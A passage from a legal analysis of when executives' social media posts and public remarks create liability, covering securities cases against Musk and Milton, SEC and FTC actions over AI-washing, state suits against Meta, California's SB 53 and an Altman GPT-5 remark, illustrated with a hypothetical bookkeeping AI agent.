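Investors who had traded Tesla shares after the 2018 posts brought their own case, which went to trial in San Francisco in early 2023. Before the trial, Judge Edward Chen ruled that "funding secured" and the claim about investor support were untrue, and that Musk had made them recklessly. The jury still cleared Musk in only two hours (Poritz, 2026, *Musk Jury to Decide if Twitter Deal 'On Hold' Post Was Fraud*).

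The investors still had to prove that the false statements were material and had caused their losses. Musk argued that he had been serious about taking Tesla private and could have found the money. On that view, his careless wording made little difference to what investors needed to know. The jury did not explain its verdict, so it is unclear which part of the case failed.

The verdict was not a finding that the posts were accurate or that Twitter was too informal for securities law. It would also do little to help an AI company against the FTC, which does not have to prove a loss.

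### Musk's posts about buying Twitter

A second San Francisco jury reached a different result in *Pampena v. Musk*. In April 2022, Twitter's board accepted Musk's offer to buy the company for $54.20 a share. On May 13, Musk posted that the deal was "temporarily on hold" until he had details supporting Twitter's estimate that fake and spam accounts made up less than 5 percent of its users. Four days later, he wrote that the deal "cannot move forward" until Twitter's chief executive proved the figure.

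Investors who sold shares in the following months said Musk was trying to get out of his deal to buy Twitter or lower the price. He was not a Twitter executive at the time, but Rule 10b-5 applies to anyone who makes a misleading statement in connection with trading. In *Pampena v. Musk* (2023), the Northern District of California allowed part of the case to continue, and it reached trial in 2026.

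On March 20, 2026, the jury found Musk liable for both posts. It rejected two of the investors' four fraud claims (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Misled Twitter Investors Before 2022 Buyout, Jury Says*, 2026). One was that he had carried out a wider scheme to mislead investors (Mazumdaru, *Elon Musk misled Twitter shareholders, US jury finds*, 2026). The other concerned remarks on a business podcast. Such class actions rarely reach a jury, according to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about the liability of company directors and officers.

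The jurors had to estimate how much Musk's statements had lowered Twitter's share price on each trading day over about five months, because an investor's damages depend on when they sold. By contrast, customers can usually calculate a subscription refund from their bills.

Judge Charles Breyer upheld most of the verdict in July. He found "substantial evidence of falsity" in the May 13 post and thought a jury could conclude that Musk had used fake accounts as a pretext to leave the deal. But he removed liability for the May 17 post because the market had not reacted to it, so it had not caused investors' losses, according to Claims Journal's *Elon Musk's Bid to Set Aside Twitter Fraud Verdict Rejected* (2026).

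On November 23, 2026, Musk asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the verdict. He argues that nothing linked the 9.7 percent fall in Twitter's share price on May 13 to a material falsehood in his post. He also says Breyer should not have certified a class, because many investors probably did not rely on the post when they sold. A lawyer estimated that Musk could owe $2.6 billion plus interest if the verdict stands, Reuters reported in *Elon Musk asks US appeals court to throw out Twitter fraud verdict* (2026). The appeal was still pending in early December.

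In a separate case, the SEC alleged that Musk had saved $150 million by disclosing his early purchases of Twitter shares too late. A judge approved a settlement in 2026 under which his trust, not Musk himself, pays $1.5 million, although she had "serious misgivings" about it, according to Fortune (2026). The case concerned a deadline for disclosing large shareholdings, so it offers no guidance on how courts should read a post.

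### Trevor Milton and Nikola

Musk's posts about Tesla's ownership and the Twitter deal concerned transactions, whereas Trevor Milton's case was about what a product could do. Milton founded Nikola, which was developing electric and hydrogen trucks and went public in June 2020 by merging with a listed company.

Prosecutors said Milton used social media, podcasts and television interviews to reach small investors directly. Many had little investing experience and were unlikely to study company filings. He exaggerated Nikola's progress on its trucks and its production of cheap hydrogen. A company video appeared to show a truck driving under its own power, but it was rolling downhill.

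In October 2022 a federal jury in Manhattan convicted Milton of one count of securities fraud and two counts of wire fraud, and acquitted him of another securities fraud count. In December 2023 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. He remained free during his appeal, and President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, before the appeals court ruled. The pardon spared Milton the punishment without establishing that his claims were true or that fraud law does not apply to podcasts.

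The truck video is a useful comparison for AI demonstrations. A staged video of the bookkeeping agent could mislead customers even if the chief executive posted it in good faith. It could also lead to a securities fraud case if the company was raising money and the executive knew that an employee, not the agent, was entering the figures.

### Tesla's self-driving claims and the safe harbor

Investors have had less success when an executive was enthusiastic about a technology that existed. In 2024, a federal court in California dismissed *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, a suit over Musk's remarks between 2019 and 2023 about the safety, abilities and progress of Tesla's self-driving technology.

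Many of the statements were predictions, and the 1995 law's safe harbor protects certain forward-looking statements by public companies and people acting for them. A prediction can qualify if the company accompanies it with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors fail to prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. A chief executive's post about next year's features may therefore qualify even without a warning.

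An earlier Tesla case shows how the warnings work. Investors sued after Tesla missed its Model 3 production targets. In 2018 the court dismissed their complaint because the projections were forward-looking and came with cautionary language, but it allowed them to amend the complaint. A&O Shearman quotes the judge as saying that securities laws "do not punish companies for failing to achieve targets".

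The *Lamontagne* investors argued that Tesla had lost the safe harbor because of its 2018 settlement with the SEC. A company cannot use the safe harbor for three years after certain orders that prohibit it from violating antifraud rules. The court rejected the argument because Tesla's settlement concerned its controls over disclosures, and the rule on those controls was not an antifraud provision.

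The court considered "absurdly safe" and "superhuman" too vague for investors to rely on. It treated a claim that Tesla's safety "bears out in the statistics" as more than puffery, because someone could check the statistics. According to Goodwin, the investors lost on the checkable claims as well, because they had not adequately alleged that any of them was false. Later research and crash reports could not show what was true when Musk spoke.

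In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the investors' suit. Musk had called the technology "capable of zero intervention drives", which the investors took as a claim that it was already fully autonomous. The judges disagreed, noting that Musk had also said he still sometimes had to intervene. They read "capable of" to mean that some drives needed no intervention, not that all of them did.

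The judges treated at least four of the eight statements about timing as opinions. To challenge those, the investors would have had to show, for example, that Musk did not honestly believe his schedule. The investors cited Tesla's letters to California regulators, but Tesla did not say in them that the schedule was impossible. Tesla had told the regulators that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", which suggests that he was optimistic and is weak evidence that he lied.

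The investors also failed to show scienter. Musk had said he was deeply involved in the engineering, but they could not identify anything he had learned that contradicted his statements. His sales of many Tesla shares might suggest a motive, but he made them after the alleged truth had come out, when he needed money to buy Twitter. Tesla had also warned investors repeatedly that the technology might take longer than planned.

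The Ninth Circuit panel refused to reconsider the case in January 2026 (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026). Other investors have since brought a similar suit. Tesla asked a court in April to dismiss it, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" (Ruscoe, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*, 2026).

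An AI company could use these decisions to defend a forecast that its agent will do taxes by next year, but they are less useful for defending a false statement about what the agent does today. The safe harbor does not cover statements of present fact, and a warning that something might go wrong is misleading if the company knows it already has.

### AI washing cases

AI washing means claiming that a product or business uses AI when it doesn't, or overstating how well it uses AI. The best-known cases involve businesses ranging from investment advice to drive-through restaurants.

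| Company | Claim | Main channels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | SEC filings, a press release and its website | Settled in 2024 for $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | Its website and social media | Settled in 2024 for $175,000 |
| Kubient | Customers had paid to test its AI product | Materials for two share offerings | 2024 consent judgment against its former chief executive |
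| Presto Automation | Its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | SEC filings and other public statements | Settled in 2025 with no penalty |
| Nate | Its AI completed online purchases | Pitches to private investors | Criminal and SEC charges against its founder in 2025 |

In March 2024, the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, neither of which admitted or denied the findings. Delphia had told clients that their data made its AI better at predicting which companies would succeed, but it had not built the system it described. The SEC did not need Rule 10b-5 for these cases because investment advisers owe their clients additional duties, some of which the SEC can enforce without proving scienter.

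Presto's product, Presto Voice, took orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found that all the units Presto first deployed used another company's technology, which it had not disclosed. Presto later introduced its own version and said it eliminated human order taking, but people still had to help with the vast majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine, citing Presto's cooperation and financial condition. The SEC relied partly on a provision of the Securities Act of 1933 that a company can violate through negligence alone.

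These cases show that securities law, like consumer law, does not always require proof of scienter. An investor suing under Rule 10b-5 has to prove it, but the SEC can sometimes choose a provision that does not require it. A chief executive who carelessly repeats an engineer's inflated figure while selling shares may therefore defeat the investors' suit but still be liable in an SEC action.

The case of Kubient, a digital advertising company, is closer to ordinary accounting fraud. The SEC alleged that its future chief executive fabricated reports to suggest that customers had taken part in tests of Kubient AI. Goodwin reported that the company recorded $1.3 million in revenue for work it never did, then raised $33 million with materials that praised the product. The finance chief and the head of the audit committee also faced charges because they allegedly learned the truth and did not correct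 the company's claims.

Nate was a private start-up whose app let people buy from online stores with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million from investors. Federal prosecutors and the SEC charged him with fraud in April 2025, alleging that he had told investors the app used AI to complete purchases when the real automation rate was effectively zero. Contractors, including workers in a Philippine call center, allegedly entered the orders by hand. The case shows that an AI founder can face fraud charges even if the company has not sold shares to the public.

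Presto and Nate resemble the bookkeeping company more closely than the other three, because both allegedly attributed human work to AI. If accountants secretly correct the agent's work every month, the company has misled customers about what they are buying and investors about its costs. An agent that needs a person for every customer costs much more to expand than software that runs by itself.

None of the five cases depended mainly on a post from a chief executive's personal account. Regulators had more formal statements to use, as they did in the FTC's AI cases. Posts can still serve as evidence. If Saniger had boasted online that no human touched an order, prosecutors could have compared that claim with the contractors' records.

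### Posts during a share offering

AI companies that offered shares in 2026 faced further limits on what they could say. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company planning to sell shares to the public generally may not offer them before it has filed a registration statement, the detailed disclosure document for the sale. After filing, it must still follow rules about written offers, which can include social media posts. Lawyers call this time the quiet period, although the company does not have to be silent.

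A post can count as an "offer" without mentioning shares if it builds public interest in the company before the sale. In 2004, while Google was preparing to go public, *Playboy* published an interview that Google's founders had given months earlier. Google added the interview's text to its registration statement, which made the company legally responsible for what they had said. Salesforce postponed its offering the same year after its chief executive cooperated with a newspaper profile.

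The rules have since become more flexible. A company that has regularly released factual information about its business can usually keep doing so if the information is meant for customers or suppliers. This exception does not cover forecasts. The bookkeeping company could announce a new payroll feature in its usual way. A sudden series of podcast interviews about how the agent will transform the economy would be harder to justify, especially if the chief executive had rarely given interviews before.

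To defend a quiet-period post under this exception, the company's lawyers would want to describe it as ordinary product marketing aimed at customers. But a customer or the FTC could then quote that argument as evidence that the post was commercial speech. The company could argue that the post was neither an offer of shares nor product marketing, but few launch posts fit that description.

A post that violates these rules can lead the SEC to delay the offering, and in some cases buyers can return their shares and demand their money back. Even an accurate post can violate the rules, because they control when and how a company offers shares.

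False statements in the registration statement itself carry greater risk because buyers can hold the company liable without proving scienter, even if it made an honest mistake. If the bookkeeping company copies "closes your books every month by itself" from the chief executive's post into that document, investors no longer have to show what the executive knew. The statutory safe harbor for predictions also does not apply to initial public offerings, so "By next year it will do your taxes" has less protection during the offering than it would a year later, when the company is filing regular public reports.

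Nikola avoided some of these limits by merging with a listed company. Prosecutors said this let Milton make many of his claims when the rules for a traditional public offering would have stopped him from speaking publicly.

Many private companies raise money under an exemption that prohibits them from advertising the sale to the general public. If a founder posts "we're raising a new round, message me", the company could lose that exemption. Another exemption permits public advertising, but the company must take reasonable steps to verify that every buyer meets certain tests of wealth, income or expertise.

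### What carries over to consumer law

The securities cases give consumer lawyers good evidence about whether an executive's post is the company's statement. A company that tells investors to follow its chief executive's account will find it hard to tell customers that the account is personal. The FTC or a customer would still have to connect the particular post to the product, but a notice like Tesla's is public, and anyone suing over a later product claim can use it as evidence.

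Informality is also no defense in either field. Goodwin concluded from *Lamontagne* that posts may receive the same scrutiny as earnings calls and official filings, even though posts often lack the cautions those contain. In *Pampena*, the verdict went against Musk even though his message was only a few words on Twitter. There is no reason to apply consumer law more leniently, because many customers will read the post and none of the formal documents.

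Rulings against investors are a much weaker guide than rulings for them to whether a remark misled customers. A court that dismisses a case for lack of scienter has not decided whether customers were deceived. The safe harbor protects predictions only from certain securities claims, so a company may defeat an investor suit over a promised feature even if the promise misled someone who paid for a subscription because of it. Whether a post moved the share price is also irrelevant to a customer who never owned the shares.

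Courts also expect investors to read more of a company's disclosures than they expect customers to read. Dsuvia, a painkiller that dissolves under the tongue, had the slogan "Tongue and Done". The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drug promotion, objected that the slogan made the drug seem simpler to use than it was. Investors then sued under Rule 10b-5 over the slogan's use on a banner advertisement and a tabletop display, and over the chief executive's remarks at a conference. According to Cooley (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that, given the company's other disclosures, the investors had not adequately alleged either falsity or scienter. The bookkeeping company might likewise defeat a shareholder suit if its annual report explained that customers still need an accountant, but a hardware store owner who subscribed after reading the post would have had no reason to open it.

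## Who can bring a case and what follows

The hardware store owner who believed the bookkeeping post wants a refund, the rival software maker wants the company to delete the post, and a state attorney general may want a penalty big enough to deter other companies. The FTC has the easiest case to prove but limited power to recover money. Customers can sue for money, but often not as a group.

### What the FTC can recover

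Until 2021 the FTC usually took deception cases straight to federal court and asked the judge to order refunds. It relied on Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows a court to issue a permanent injunction against someone who "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this section does not authorize monetary relief. A lower court had ordered the operator of a payday lending business to pay $1.27 billion. After *AMG*, the FTC can still use Section 13(b) to stop a company from repeating a claim, but not to make the company return the money it made from that claim.

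The FTC can still seek money under Section 19. If a company has broken one of the agency's consumer protection rules, the FTC can go directly to court for refunds, damages or the cancellation of contracts. Otherwise it must first win an administrative case and obtain a final order. It must then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which is harder than proving deception.

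An exaggerated product claim usually doesn't break a specific rule, so the FTC would probably have to take the slower route to challenge the bookkeeping post. The agency could go directly to court if the chief executive had posed as a satisfied customer, because that would violate the 2024 rule on reviews and testimonials.

Civil penalties go to the government instead of to buyers, and a company does not face them for a first violation of Section 5 alone. The FTC can seek them in three main situations:

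- The company violates a Commission order that already applies to it.
- It knowingly breaks an FTC rule.
- It does something that it knows the Commission has found unfair or deceptive in an earlier case, even one against a different company.

The FTC sends companies copies of its earlier findings to establish knowledge in the third situation. In April 2023 it sent almost 700 companies a notice about unsupported product claims. The findings must come from a case that ended in a contested order, so the FTC cannot use its settlements with AI companies. In 2025 the maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation.

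Companies that settle can agree to terms that the FTC would struggle to win in court. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The settlement also bars the company from claiming, without enough evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer. If DoNotPay violates that term, the FTC can seek civil penalties that were not available the first time, so a founder's careless post is much riskier for a company that has already settled.

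### The right to cancel Evolv contracts

Under its settlement with the FTC, the security scanner company Evolv had to tell certain schools that they could cancel their contracts within 60 days of receiving notice (*Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, 2024). A school that canceled would owe only the fees due by the cancellation date. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

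The offer covered schools and districts that had signed contracts between April 1, 2022, and June 30, 2023. It excluded those that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, bought 15 or more, or deployed additional scanners more than 45 days after the first. Many of the excluded schools could see how the scanners worked before buying them or adding more, so they would have had a harder time blaming the marketing.

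The two Republican commissioners at the time disagreed about whether the FTC could obtain this right under Section 13(b). Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the rest of the settlement but thought the cancellation right rewrote the contracts and gave schools what amounted to a refund. Congress listed rescission and reformation of contracts as remedies in Section 19 but not in Section 13(b). She gave the example of a car dealer who deceives a buyer into purchasing an extended warranty. In her view, an injunction could stop the dealer from deceiving the next buyer but could not undo that purchase.

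*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) acknowledges that the FTC was "on the very edge of its authority". Ferguson still supported the cancellation right because Evolv was enforcing contracts it had allegedly won through deception, which he regarded as a continuing violation. The order only stopped Evolv from collecting future payments from schools that canceled. Rescission would have restored both sides to their positions before the sale, including by returning the schools' money.

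Ferguson's argument fits the wording of Section 13(b), but Holyoak is right that a school released from two years of payments has received something worth money. No court has settled the disagreement, because Evolv consented to the order. Even on Ferguson's view, the remedy would help only some of the bookkeeping company's customers. A customer three months into an annual contract could avoid the remaining nine payments, but a customer on a month-to-month plan can already leave and would get nothing back.

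The Evolv order also binds company officers who have received notice of it. In connection with promoting or selling the scanners, they may not make unsupported claims, express or implied, about the scanners' accuracy, testing or use of AI. The order makes no exception for interviews or personal accounts, so an officer who makes such a claim while promoting the scanners on a podcast could be in contempt of court.

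### When a competitor can sue

The Lanham Act covers false statements in "commercial advertising or promotion", but Congress did not define the phrase. Many courts start with a four-part test from *Gordon & Breach v. American Institute of Physics* (1994), a New York case about a study that compared the value for money of physics journals. The statement has to be:

1. commercial speech;
2. by someone who competes with the person suing;
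3. made to influence customers to buy the speaker's goods or services; and
4. spread widely enough among the relevant buyers to count as advertising or promotion in that industry.

The physics societies in that case had published the study in their own journals, where it had full First Amendment protection. But the judge treated it as promotion when they handed out copies to librarians, who decide which journals to buy. A company can likewise turn a protected remark into promotion by how it later uses the remark.

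Courts have largely abandoned the second requirement. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court allowed a company to sue over false advertising even though it did not compete directly with the advertiser. The Ninth Circuit then dropped the requirement in *Ariix v. NutriSearch* (2021), a case about a supposedly independent guide to nutritional supplements. An accounting firm might therefore be able to sue over the bookkeeping post, even if it sells no software. "You don't need an accountant for this any more" is aimed at the firm's clients, and if clients cited the post when they left, the firm could have better evidence of harm than the rival software company.

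How widely a speaker must spread a statement depends on the market. In a 2002 case, a boutique alleged that employees of the fashion company Fendi had disparaged its goods to shoppers. A federal appeals court held that 27 oral remarks were too few in a market with thousands of customers. Another appeals court has said that a single presentation can be enough if there are very few potential buyers. A public launch post would usually reach enough people. A single reply to a hospital chain's purchasing manager could also be enough if there are only a few such customers.

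No appeals court appears to have decided how the test applies to a chief executive's personal post about a product, but existing decisions give some indication. In *Enigma Software v. Bleeping Computer* (2016), a federal judge in New York let a security software company sue over a moderator's posts in an online help forum. The posts criticized the company's product and steered readers toward alternatives that earned the forum's owner commissions. The judge did not treat the informal setting as a defense. Courts have given more protection to remarks made to journalists, as in the taxi cooperative's suit against Uber. In 2003 an appeals court likewise refused to treat a New York gallery's comments to an art magazine as advertising, because a reporter had approached the gallery about a matter of public concern. A chief executive who starts a thread to announce a product cannot make that argument.

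A competitor that wins can get a court order against the claim. Since 2020, courts have presumed that a proven violation causes irreparable harm, which makes such an order easier to get. The competitor may also recover the company's profits from the false claim and its own losses, which a judge can increase up to threefold. A competitor may have the most reason to act quickly, because it loses sales for as long as the post stays up.

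### Arbitration and class waivers

Many customers agree to arbitration when they create an account. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private decision maker instead of a court. Companies usually combine it with a class waiver, in which customers give up the right to sue as a group. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for U.S. consumers, for example, contained both and gave new users 30 days to opt out.

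The Supreme Court has made these clauses difficult to avoid. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that they had paid $30.22 in sales tax on a phone that AT&T advertised as free. California law would have let them bring a class action despite their contract, but the Court held that federal arbitration law overrode the state law. Two years later, in a case against American Express, the Court enforced a class waiver even though proving an individual claim would cost more than the claim was worth.

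Arbitration also reduced the number of people who could join the Tesla buyers' case. Thomas LoSavio originally sued with four other drivers, but the court sent the other four to arbitration. The damages classes Judge Lin later certified covered people who had bought before Tesla's contracts included an arbitration clause, or who had opted out of it. Most later buyers had not opted out, so they would have been excluded even if they could prove they had read Tesla's claim about its hardware.

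Customers can respond by filing thousands of individual claims at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate separately with about 5,000 couriers, with fees of $1,900 per case, or about $9.5 million in total. If all 5,000 of the bookkeeping company's subscribers filed individual claims, the fees could exceed the refunds. Companies have since rewritten many of their clauses so that arbitrators hear similar claims in batches, and courts have disagreed about which versions are fair.

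Some consumer statutes protect only individuals, which is another difficulty for the small firms in the bookkeeping example. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act covers purchases for personal, family or household use, so a hardware store cannot sue under it over business software. The store can sue under the state's unfair competition law, but only to recover what it paid for the software, not other losses such as a tax penalty.

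Arbitration clauses do not prevent the FTC or a state attorney general from suing, because neither has agreed to them. If a company has a strong clause, the most serious consumer case over an executive's remark may therefore come from a state.

### The states' cases against Meta

State attorneys general have relied on leaders' remarks most extensively in their cases against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Twenty-nine states jointly sued the company in federal court in California, alleging that it had designed its platforms to encourage compulsive use by teenagers while assuring the public that the platforms were safe. They cited more than a hundred statements, including several from testimony to Congress in 2021. In one, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said, "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive."

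Meta argued that 95 of the statements had nothing to do with trade because executives had made them to investors, legislators, a foreign court or audiences at technology conferences. In *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the deception claims on that basis. She noted that the states define "trade or commerce" broadly. Meta provides its services in exchange for users' personal data, which it uses to sell advertising, so its conduct could meet those definitions even though users pay nothing. Companies that offer free chatbots could face a similar argument if they make money from their users in other ways.

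The judge accepted that a remark on an earnings call is, on its face, addressed to investors. But the news media report such calls widely, and Meta knew that. She left a jury to decide whether particular remarks were too far removed from consumers.

Meta argued that its executives' testimony was covered by a doctrine that protects people from liability for petitioning the government. The states had evidence that Meta planned to spread the testimony to parents and other members of the public in messaging campaigns. Gonzalez Rogers held that a company cannot gain immunity for a public message by also delivering it to Congress. An AI executive who asks legislators to change a law is well protected, but much less so if the company promotes a clip of the testimony to customers.

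Meta also claimed First Amendment protection for four opinions, three of them from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. One of the four was that social apps can benefit mental health by helping people feel connected. The judge thought a jury could see these remarks either as contributions to a public debate or as attempts to reassure customers and improve the brand. She followed *Ariix* in treating commercial speech as more than offers to sell. This view is considerably broader than that of some Fifth Circuit decisions, and it would cover many AI executives' general assurances about safety.

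In the ruling, Gonzalez Rogers did not decide whether any particular remark was commercial, false or puffery, because the states had not yet given the court a final list of statements. She also refused the states' request to rule in advance that the statements met the commerce requirement. She later described some of the statements as "quite generic", according to the Daily Journal, and considered narrowing the list for trial. The trial never produced a verdict. Law360's *How States' 'Perry Mason Moment' Led To $17B Meta Deal* reports that the states' lawyers changed strategy partway through, and Meta agreed to a $17.1 billion settlement.

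Massachusetts brought its own case against Meta, and its deception claim rests on public statements by the company's chief executive, its global head of safety and the head of Instagram, according to PPC Land. The state's highest court let the case continue in April 2026. Volokh (2026) notes in *Massachusetts High Court* that the court did not decide whether Meta had broken state law or whether it had a First Amendment defense.

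### New Mexico's $25 billion penalty

New Mexico took Meta to trial twice in 2026 and won both times. The second case concerned privacy and began with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data from as many as 87 million Facebook profiles. Hendricks (2026) reports in *Potential $219 billion penalty* that jurors reviewed public statements by Zuckerberg, former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg and other executives. The subjects included hate speech, users' control of their data and Meta's promise to investigate suspicious apps.

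On September 25 the jury found 26 of 29 statements misleading. The defense had some success, including on claims about removing COVID-19 misinformation, according to Schuettler (2026), in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*. Jurors found about 43.9 million violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act, each with a maximum penalty of $5,000. Judge Francis Mathew concluded that the law justified nearly $219.5 billion, then reduced the amount to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that Mathew found the company had continued making promises after its employees warned that it could not keep them.

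The number of violations was so high because the jury counted the Facebook users or state residents who were the audience for each misleading statement, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). In the earlier trial, about child safety, a different judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. That jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty for each, a total of $375 million, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million toward repairing the harm to young people's mental health.

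How a court counts violations could matter more to an AI company than the size of the penalty for each one. Suppose 200,000 residents of a state saw the chief executive's post, and 5,000 of them subscribed to the bookkeeping agent because of it. At $5,000 per violation, the maximum penalty is $25 million if the court counts the subscribers and $1 billion if it counts everyone who saw the post.

Meta argued in the privacy case that the state had not shown that any New Mexican saw, relied on or was harmed by the statements. The Tesla buyers' class action failed on appeal for lack of similar evidence, but Meta lost at trial anyway. The company plans to appeal. Its chief legal officer called the lawsuit an attempt to impose "a tax on speech", and its lawyers argue that so large a penalty violates constitutional limits on excessive fines. Until an appeals court considers those arguments, the $25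 billion figure is a poor guide to what other companies would pay. The verdict is better evidence of how jurors respond when executives' public promises conflict with their employees' private warnings.

States have begun bringing consumer protection cases against AI companies, but none of the cases appears to have led to a ruling on a leader's remark. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarized patients' records. The state objected to error rates the company advertised, including a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

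### California's law on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies whether or not a remark is marketing. It covers frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold only the largest models reach. The law bars them from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with making biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control.

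Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing these risks. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the law prohibits them from making false or misleading statements about whether they follow their framework. If the chief executive of such a company tells a podcast host that "every model passes our full set of safety tests before anyone can use it," the remark could violate SB 53 even if it wasn't meant to sell anything. The same would apply to testimony, a reply to a critic or an essay about policy. Exaggerating a danger could also be a violation, for example if a leader tried to make a model seem more powerful by falsely claiming that it could design a new virus.

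The law does not apply to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A chief executive who sincerely believes that every model passed, but never asked the safety team, may not meet the reasonableness condition. The exception makes the law more forgiving than the FTC's deception test but stricter than the main securities fraud rule. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators added the exception while amending the bill and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

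Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, and only from developers with revenue above $500 million. For those companies, $1 million is a small sum. A finding that one of them had misled the public about a catastrophic risk could do more damage, because investors and customers could cite it in their own cases.

One objection to the law is that it gives companies a reason to stop talking about catastrophic risk. The good-faith exception reduces this danger, and large developers must still publish their frameworks and the results of their risk assessments. A company could also challenge the law under the First Amendment, because California is restricting speech that may not be commercial. The state could probably defend the law more easily when applying it to false statements about a company's own safety procedures than to disputed predictions about what AI will do.

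In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied it. As of early December, the attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case over a misleading statement.

### EU and British definitions

European consumer law regulates commercial practices, a broader category than advertising. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive defines them as any act, omission or representation by a trader that is "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply" of a product to consumers. A trader includes anyone acting on a business's behalf, so a chief executive's post about a product can qualify even if nobody paid the platform. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 sets a slightly looser test, requiring only that the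 practice relate to the promotion or supply of a product, and the competition regulator can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. A general remark about the future of AI would probably fall outside both definitions. Both laws define consumers as individuals acting outside their business, so the small firms that bought the bookkeeping agent would have to rely on separate, narrower rules about misleading advertising to businesses.

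### When the leader is personally liable

Under the FTC Act, the agency can obtain an order against a leader for a company's deception only if the leader took part directly in the deceptive practice or had the authority to control it. To obtain money from the leader, the agency must also prove knowledge. Courts accept proof that the leader actually knew of the deception, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or was aware that deception was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out.

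The FTC applied the first part of this test to the people who ran POM Wonderful. It held the owners, Stewart and Lynda Resnick, and the president, Matthew Tupper, personally liable for the company's advertising. Tupper argued that the Resnicks had the final say, but the Commission included him in its order because he had helped review and edit advertisements and had managed the company's daily business. The D.C. Circuit upheld his liability. Because the FTC was seeking an order and not money, it did not have to show that Tupper knew the health claims lacked support. Such an order still binds a person at their next company, which matters in the AI industry because founders often start several companies.

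In its 2025 complaint against Air AI, the FTC sought money and named the owners Caleb Maddix, Ryan O'Donnell and Thomas Lancer as defendants. The agency alleged violations of Section 5 and of its rules on telemarketing and business opportunities. The rule violations allowed it to use the quicker route to refunds under Section 19. Naming the owners can help the agency recover money when a small company has already spent what its customers paid.

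A chief executive who writes a misleading post has taken part directly, so the FTC does not need to show who approved an advertisement or attended a meeting. It is harder to hold a leader responsible for what the company failed to say. In private lawsuits over harm to young users, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed claims that Zuckerberg was personally liable for hiding Meta's risks. According to Courthouse News, she found that the plaintiffs had described no instance in which he "directed the suppression of material information". In New Mexico, too, the penalties were against Meta, although many of the misleading statements in the privacy case were Zuckerberg's or Sandberg's.

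The bookkeeping company's chief executive could therefore face an FTC order over the post even if the executive believed it. To make the executive pay, the agency would also need evidence of knowledge, such as a report from the engineers showing that most customers' books needed correction. If no such report existed because the executive had told the engineers not to test the agent until after the launch, the FTC could use that instruction as evidence instead.

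## The test applied to real remarks by AI company leaders

The invented bookkeeping post makes clearer claims than most real remarks by AI executives, who tend to mix product claims with impressions and forecasts. The assessments below are analysis, not court rulings, and apply the legal tests to what journalists and other observers reported. A company's internal documents could change the answer in several cases.

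### Altman on GPT-5

On August 6, 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told journalists that GPT-5 "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic", Fortune (2025) reported. At the livestreamed launch the next day, he said that using it was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand", according to PBS.

The second version is riskier for the company. At the briefing, Altman described how GPT-5 felt compared with GPT-3, which had felt like a high school student, and GPT-4, which had felt like a college student, as BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reported. On the livestream he still said "like", but "legitimate" makes the comparison sound literal, and "anything" allows no exceptions. OpenAI ran the event and was releasing the model that day, so it could hardly deny that the remark was commercial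 speech or that Altman was speaking for the company.

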